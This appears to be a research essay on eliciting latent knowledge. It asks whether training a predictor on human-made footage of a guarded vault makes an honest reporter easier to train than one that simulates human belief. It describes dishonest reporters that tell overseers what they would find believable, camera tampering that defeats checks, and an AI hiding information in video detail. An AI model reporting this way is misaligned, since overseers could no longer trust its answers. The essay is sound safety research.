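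So training on huge numbers of photographs taken by people had not, by itself, led large models to arrange objects as people do. The models already had most of the information needed for a more human arrangement, since a limited number of human judgments brought them much closer to it. This is encouraging about what a predictor might contain, but less encouraging for the argument from human-made cameras, because the improvement came from people's judgments and not from the photographs.

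### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

A photograph can also contain useful information that its maker never noticed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) studied pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misname them. The paper argued that the network was responding to patterns that really do predict the label, whereas a common assumption had been that such errors came from some defect in the network.

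They define a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst possible small change to each picture. A feature that passes only the first test is predictive but fragile.

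To find out whether ordinary photographs contain many fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look random to people. They altered each picture imperceptibly until a trained network classified it as another, randomly chosen class, and then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these pictures correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. The new network could only have learned to do this from patterns in the altered pictures that people do not see.

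Later work limits the conclusion. In a published discussion of the paper, Nakkiran (2019) built altered pictures that fool a network without teaching another network anything useful, so some errors of this kind are defects. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the fragile features with training methods that do not use labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, and found them much less useful there. The features look more like shortcuts for learning labels than general facts about the world, and ARC's predictor receives no labels.

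Training on raw footage encourages a predictor to learn imperceptible patterns, because it rewards accuracy on every pixel, including pixels no viewer cares about. Some of these patterns come from the camera. A lens bends different colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves faint coloured edges away from the centre of the picture, and compression leaves traces at the borders of the blocks it processes. These patterns are products of human engineering, but they don't correspond to any concept people use when they watch a video.

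The traces a camera leaves in its images could contain the information the vault's owner needs. If a thief puts a screen in front of the lens, the camera records a picture that another camera has already captured, and the traces may appear twice or fail to line up. The image would look perfect to the owner, but the predictor could use the mismatch to forecast what happens when the screen moves. The human-made camera would then have given the predictor evidence of the theft in a form the owner has no word for.

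## Whether human concepts inside the predictor make its knowledge easier to elicit

If the first three premises of the argument from human-made cameras hold, a probe can find a variable in the predictor's activity that is 1 when the diamond is in the room and 0 when it is gone. The fourth premise is that such a variable makes an honest reporter easier to train.

### A short dictionary

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers to questions that people can judge, so developers need another way to favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on complexity, which would favour the simpler of two reporters that answer equally well. Developers could apply it by stopping training early or pushing the reporter's weights toward zero. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about what they see, whereas the translator needs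 only an entry for each concept.

A ready-made diamond variable makes that entry very short. Picking out one variable from a list takes

length of entry in bits = log₂(number of variables)

For a predictor with a billion variables, that is about 30 bits, and doubling the predictor's size adds one more. An entry would be longer if the concept were spread over many components, as the direction of motion is in V-JEPA 2, but it would probably still be much shorter than a model of a person.

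A short entry would also make labelling mistakes, which favour the human simulator, less dangerous. Christiano and colleagues point out that if 10,000 examples are enough to train the honest reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is low enough, because the training set will probably contain no mistakes. If a ready-made variable cut the number to 100, a rate well below one in 100 would be low enough. They expect the honest reporter to need the most data in the hardest cases, where it is complicated compared with the predictor.

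So the fourth premise has a good argument behind it. Christiano and colleagues themselves expect that if a single neuron holds the answer, researchers will find that neuron fairly easily by inspecting the network or training a simple reporter. But they add that researchers might instead find a neuron for "a person thinks there is a diamond", and would have to check how it relates to the other neurons.

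### When translation costs more than imitation

ARC's counterexample to the complexity penalty is a very large predictor. The translator can keep getting more complex as the predictor grows, but the human simulator's complexity depends on how people think, so it stays the same. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room, and the predictor represents the room as rigid bodies, then as molecules, then as atoms, then as fields. Each step adds another layer between its variables and the answer, until eventually imitating a person is simpler than translating. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't realistic and that the physical world has finite complexity, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

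Their Game of Life example makes the comparison more precise. People in that world know a few types of object by size and behaviour, such as one with four cells that stays still and one with 13 that travels in a straight line. To answer questions about an object, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells, so the entry grows in proportion to the pattern. The rules people use to describe the object's behaviour grow more slowly.

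As an invented example, suppose the rules for one object take 200 bits. At one bit per cell, a pattern in a box of 5 by 6 cells takes 30 bits, so translation takes fewer bits than imitation. A pattern in a box of 100 by 100 cells takes 10,000 bits. If the rules still take about 200, translation takes about 50 times as many bits as imitation.

A predictor that already had a variable for each object would have done this work. The reporter would only need to know where to find that variable, no matter how many cells made up the object. The third premise therefore removes ARC's counterexample for the concepts it covers.

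It would also remove some of the Alignment Research Center's other objections. Many of the counterexamples in its *ELK prize results* assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's knowledge. One group of proposals compared two worlds with identical footage, where the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other. A reporter that simulates a human gives the same answer in both, so the entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state.

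ARC replied that a dishonest reporter could treat that state as a source of random numbers and use it to pick any story that fits the footage, so its answers would vary without being true. But such a reporter still has to contain a model of what a person would find believable. If the honest reporter needs only 30 bits, the dishonest one is no longer simpler.

Other methods could fail even if the predictor stores every fact in human concepts. Some entrants proposed letting the reporter read only a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables. The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor might store facts in the order it inferred them, so that "the diamond is gone" could be the third entry on one night and the ninetieth on another.

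A proposal to penalise abrupt changes in the reporter's answers has a similar problem. Suppose a robber takes one second to raise a screen in front of the camera, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. At 24 frames a second, the sixth attempt can fit between two frames. Someone watching the footage would see every earlier attempt but miss that one, so the human simulator's answer would change abruptly although the events hardly differ. The penalty should therefore favour honesty. But if the predictor described the room in sentences, inserting the word "not" would reverse the meaning, and the honest reporter's answer could change abruptly too. Sentences are about as human a format as a predictor could use, but they would make this method less useful.

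### The fallible test for a tree

The argument so far assumes that only the honest reporter has a short dictionary. The AI researcher Leo Gao gives a reason to doubt this in *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, which asks what a model would learn from predicting a person who looks at things and decides whether they are trees.

The person applies some test to what she sees. A good enough fake can pass the test, because she may not know enough biology to tell the difference. If she applies the test often, a variable for its result helps predict what she will say and do, including when she is wrong.

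She is also trying to refer to whether the object really is a tree, beyond whether it passes her test. Gao tries to define this as what she would eventually conclude if she kept improving her understanding in ways she approves of, such as studying a biology textbook. But she might never settle on an answer, settle on a wrong one, or take far too long, so the "real" concept may not be well defined. Even if it is, her current test is more useful for predicting her behaviour.

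Let T be whether the object is a tree, B whether it passes her test, and A what she does next. If what she sees influences her actions only through the test, then

P(A | B, T) = P(A | B)

Once the predictor has B, adding T doesn't improve its forecast of her behaviour at all.

Gao says in a footnote that the argument applies to images and video as well as text. Gao also describes a possible superhuman model that uses most of its circuits to work out what will happen, in its own ontology, and a smaller set to predict people in more human terms. If the model doesn't need the smaller set, which is possible, a large enough reporter could still end up containing a human simulator.

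A short dictionary loses its advantage if the predictor also has a variable for "a person would think the diamond is there", because the dishonest reporter (the human simulator) then also needs only an address of about 30 bits. A complexity penalty would not favor either reporter, since the human-shaped data have given the predictor both the concept the human simulator needs and the one the honest translator needs.

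Christiano and colleagues discuss reporters that reuse the predictor's model of people, but they concentrate on a reporter that simulates people by itself. They consider this the simpler and more general counterexample, because it applies even if the predictor has no model of people, and preventing reuse would not rule it out. If we grant the third premise, reuse becomes more important, because a penalty that favours a 30-bit entry would exclude a reporter that has to build a model of a person from scratch, but not one that can reuse the predictor's.

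How many human concepts we can find in the predictor depends on the footage. The owner watches the vault from elsewhere, so her beliefs don't affect the next frame. But a guard who patrols the room raises the alarm when the pedestal *looks* empty and walks past when it holds a convincing fake. To predict his movements, the predictor needs something like the test he uses to decide whether anything is missing.

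Hand-held video makes it even more useful for the predictor to model what people think they see. Xue and colleagues found that a camera's path carries information about the activity being filmed. Someone filming a fake diamond she believes is real will keep it in view just as she would a real one. Framing is one of the strongest human influences on internet video, and it may therefore help the human simulator as much as the direct translator. A fixed camera in an empty vault helps both much less.

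Gao's argument is weaker for a predictor that also has to forecast what the objects themselves do. Over several months of footage, a real tree grows and drops its leaves, while a papier-mâché one sags in the rain. Distinguishing the two helps a predictor forecast that footage, whatever passers-by believe. The argument applies best to recordings of human judgments, and to fakes that behave on camera like real objects.

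### What Gao hopes for, and how readers replied

Gao's main reason for optimism is that some abstractions may be universal. The concept "actually a tree" might be useful within the predictor's ontology, or easy to derive from it. With good enough supervision, translating the predictor's best guess could then be easier than imitating a person. But Gao expects the predictor's ontology to diverge further from ours as the model becomes more capable, especially once it passes human ability. Gao doesn't test this, and the earlier comparisons between large models and people gave mixed results.

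A model can also understand a question without having the answer in usable form. Gao imagines a room containing a person and a computer that predicts camera footage by simulating every molecule. Telling the person we want to know what is *actually* happening doesn't help much, because somebody still has to work that out from the simulated molecules. A network may never learn to do this if training never requires it.

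Even when people write the text and design its encoding, a model may have to deal with categories that people don't use. Language models receive text as numbered chunks, and in Gao's example the word "tree" has four numbers, depending on whether it is capitalized and whether a space comes before it. Yet the same number can stand for a family tree or an oak.

One reader suggested that fallible human concepts might be good enough if people only wanted an honest system to help them build its successor, and did not optimise too hard. Gao found this plausible. The argument is against the belief that things will go well with extremely capable systems simply because human abstractions exist somewhere inside them. The SmartVault's search does optimise hard, so if the reporter bases its answers on a fallible test, the search will favour plans that wrongly pass it.

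Another reader expected models that act in the real world to learn what human words refer to, since a model rewarded for cutting down a tree would have to know which object the person meant. Gao answered that the person's approval still depends on her fallible test. The model could cut down the tree and put a papier-mâché one in its place, and feedback from someone who can't tell the difference would not teach the model that the difference matters. This reply also applies to training the reporter on the owner's answers, because she can label "diamond" and "looks like a diamond" differently only when she knows which one she is looking at.

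### A perfect and permanent fake

Christiano and colleagues describe a robber who tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place. He has made sure that nobody will ever find a clue, and he will steal the diamond only if he can do so undetected.

They use the more careful robber as a counterexample to penalising reporters that wait for the predictor's later calculations. The penalty relies on the predictor working out events before it works out how they will look on camera. If a thief puts up a fake screen that eventually rips, the translator can answer "gone" as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while a human simulator has to wait to find out whether the owner will see the rip. The more careful robber tampers with the camera before taking the diamond. Once he has done so, it is clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether he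 will take it, so the penalty favours the human simulator.

The story also has a consequence for what the predictor learns. Once the fake is in place, the diamond's location affects no future frame, so the earlier formula gives

value of knowing where the diamond is = 0 bits × share of frames = 0

Human choices, such as where to aim the camera and how closely to match its colours to human vision, can make the diamond more prominent in the footage. But they can't create a reward for tracking the diamond once it no longer affects the footage.

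The predictor may track the diamond anyway. It may have learned from footage of other scenes that objects persist, and it could still apply this knowledge to what the fake hides from the camera. Training doesn't reward this, and discourages it only because it takes computation.

A slightly imperfect fake provides a small reward. Suppose the screen tears in one tampered recording out of 100, and the pedestal is then visible for a tenth of the frames. If knowing whether the diamond is there saves 40 bits in each of those frames, the average saving is

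40 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.04 bits a frame

In the earlier example, modeling the pattern of dust on the lens saved 2 bits a frame, 50 times as much as modeling the stolen diamond. A predictor with limited capacity could therefore model the dust and leave out the diamond.

If the predictor has not worked out where the diamond is, it has no hidden answer to elicit. Suppose it gives a 50% chance that the robber went through with the theft. The direct translator honestly reports 50%, which is still alarming, whereas the human simulator reports that the diamond is almost certainly safe.

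The predictor still has to model the tampering itself to predict what the camera will show, so the owner should ask whether the video shows what is happening in the vault. Christiano and colleagues think a truthful "no" would be enough for her to reject the plan, even if she never understood how the tampering worked.

The argument from human-made cameras would have to show that human-shaped data make it easy to read from the predictor whether the picture comes from the room. This is harder to show than it is for the diamond's position. In ordinary footage from a working camera, the picture always comes from the room, so a variable that tracks this is of no use to the predictor. Internet video contains some relevant examples, such as edited scenes and screens within screens, but filters like the one Assran and colleagues used may remove them. A data set can therefore be full of human activity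 and still contain few examples from which a predictor could learn to detect that a picture comes from somewhere else.

More elaborate tampering could also defeat extra sensors. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes hypothetical tiny machines that replace everything in the room with fakes. Almost any experiment would give the expected result. If someone broke an egg, for example, the machines would imitate the crack and produce a yolk.

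The same post raises the possibility of an AI that makes its video look harmless to people but hides useful information in fine numerical detail. The diamond's location could then still affect the recorded frames, through a pattern no viewer can see. Tracking that location would help a predictor that forecasts every pixel. Whether it helps depends less on who designed the camera than on what information the tampered video still contains.

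### An attack through unfamiliar physics

Christiano and colleagues also consider a different kind of failure, in which the SmartVault's AI discovers a fact about transistors that no person knows. This fact makes it possible to corrupt the memory of the camera's computer and change the picture under conditions that look harmless. The breaker pointed out that a reporter limited to human understanding would miss the attack.

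People built the environment where the attack takes place, down to the transistors, but that doesn't give the predictor a human concept for the attack. The engineers didn't intend the memory fault and don't know about it. A predictor trained on footage of successful attacks would benefit from a variable that people lack.

The owner doesn't need that variable, because she wants to know whether the diamond is in the room and whether the camera is showing it, which are both familiar ideas. Christiano and colleagues would accept an answer that leaves out the physical mechanism, as long as it doesn't describe the scene as a normal recording of a normal room. Even when the cause is alien to humans, its effect on the diamond or the camera can be described in human terms, and the reporter needs to get only that effect right.

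The best case for the fourth premise is a predictor that first infers, in alien terms, that the memory will be corrupted, and then updates a human variable for whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A reporter trained on ordinary nights to read that variable could give the right answer about an attack that nobody understands.

But the variable may track the diamond's appearance on camera rather than its presence. On every ordinary night, the diamond is on the pedestal exactly when the camera shows it there, so a variable learned from this footage could track either one, and no probe trained on the same nights could distinguish them. When the attack puts a false picture on the screen, the predictor has to forecast an image of a diamond. If it uses the variable to produce that image, the variable stays at 1 after the diamond has gone. The reporter would be reading a human concept, as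 in the third premise, but its report to the owner would still be wrong.

Sensor design, framing and the built environment do little to separate these two meanings. Footage in which the object's appearance doesn't match its real state would help, if it were labelled by someone who knows what really happened. The trusted operator in ARC's game could provide some of this footage by tampering with the camera in ways that people understand. That still leaves the original question about generalisation, which is whether a reporter trained on those cases would also be right about the transistor attack. Success is more plausible if the predictor already has a variable for the human concept, but that doesn't guarantee it.

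### What "weakens" can mean

The argument from human-made cameras can't refute the Alignment Research Center (ARC) counterexample as long as a large predictor might replace a human variable with others that forecast better. In discussing several proposals, ARC claims only that the failures it describes are possible and doesn't estimate their probability.

The argument might still make failure less likely. Write M for a severe mismatch and F for a dishonest reporter. Then

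P(F) = P(M) × P(F | M) + P(no M) × P(F | no M)

Suppose human-shaped data reduce the chance of a mismatch from 50% to 20%, and a mismatch leads to a dishonest reporter 80% of the time. The benefit then depends on how often training fails without a mismatch.

| Chance of failure without a mismatch | Overall, when mismatch is 50% likely | Overall, when mismatch is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5% | 20% |
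| 40% | 60% | 48% |

These figures are invented, but they show how much the result depends on the fourth premise. The same change in the data more than halves the risk if human concepts nearly always lead to honest reporting, but reduces it by only a fifth if the predictor's model of human belief often leads to dishonest reporting, as Gao's argument suggests it could.

Human-shaped data could also delay the failure of elicitation methods. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately simplified example of a method that works for tidy predictors with up to a billion parameters. In a realistic, messy AI, it might keep working up to a trillion, because most of the parameters would not belong to one unified model of the world. Human concepts might have a similar effect. The extra time could be valuable to someone who wants to use moderately capable AI systems for safety research, but ARC's worry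 about methods that fail with little warning would remain.

Collin Burns, an AI researcher whose work Gao discusses, cares how likely the failure is. Burns hopes to exploit regularities that trained networks happen to have, and does not require a method to work on every possible predictor. Networks often store useful features as directions in their activity, and truth has logical structure that few other features share. For example, if a statement is true, its negation is false.

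Burns and three colleagues built contrast-consistent search around this rule. The method takes pairs of opposite statements and looks for a direction in a language model's activity that gives them opposite answers, without using human labels. Across a range of question-answering tests, it was about 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly. A later reviewer thought the paper had overstated its results and did not consider the original method especially promising, but credited the work with showing that simple techniques could make progress.

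This experiment gives little direct support to the argument about cameras. Its language models learned from human-written text, and the questions stated the relevant concepts in human words. These data are far more human-shaped than footage of a vault. The direction the method found could also represent what a person would call true rather than what is true, since both obey the same rule about negation. Burns acknowledges this problem and suspects that current models may represent only what a person would call true.

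Burns expects later models to represent both versions and suggests a way to distinguish them. On questions too hard for people, the variable for human opinion should be close to 50%, while the variable for the model's own view should be close to 0% or 100%. This clue would fail on the vault's most dangerous plans, because someone watching a flawless fake would be wrongly confident that the diamond is there, and both variables would be near an extreme. Developers would have to identify the right variable on other questions and hope that it still meant the same thing during a theft.

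Burns also argues that the truth may be simple to specify, an argument Gao calls excellent. A human simulator would not know the answers to questions that nobody can yet settle, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis in mathematics is true, so even a short list of correct answers could rule it out. Among candidates that guessed at random, only about one in a million would get twenty independent yes-or-no questions right. Gao replies that a short specification can hide an enormous amount of computation. We don't have the list, and a neural network that met the specification might still be very large and hard to find by training.

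An experiment could test the fourth premise with the two predictors from the simulated vault described earlier, one trained on aimed footage and the other on random footage. Researchers would train a reporter for each using only scenes that people can judge, then test both reporters on tampered scenes in which the footage looks normal but the simulation records that the diamond is gone. They would use only tampered scenes where changing the predictor's internal representation of the tampering also changes its forecast, since otherwise the predictor might contain no knowledge of the tampering to elicit. If the aimed camera made the diamond easier to read from the predictor in ordinary scenes but did not make the reporter more likely to say it was gone in tampered ones, the third premise would hold and the fourth would fail.

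Finally, human-shaped data might confine the problem to certain questions, and Del Rivo's distinction between perceptual and theoretical concepts suggests which ones those could be. A reporter may easily give the diamond's position on an ordinary night but still be unable to explain how a transistor attack works. Even this partial success would be useful. Christiano and colleagues note that a trustworthy reporter for just one question might help somewhat, because developers could then train a more general reporter to agree with it.

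If the SmartVault's owner can get honest answers about objects but not about the camera, she can reject every plan in which the predictor still tracks the diamond out of the room. The remaining plans include those in which the camera is compromised first and the predictor no longer needs to track the diamond. A search that scores plans by their videos would not penalize them for this.
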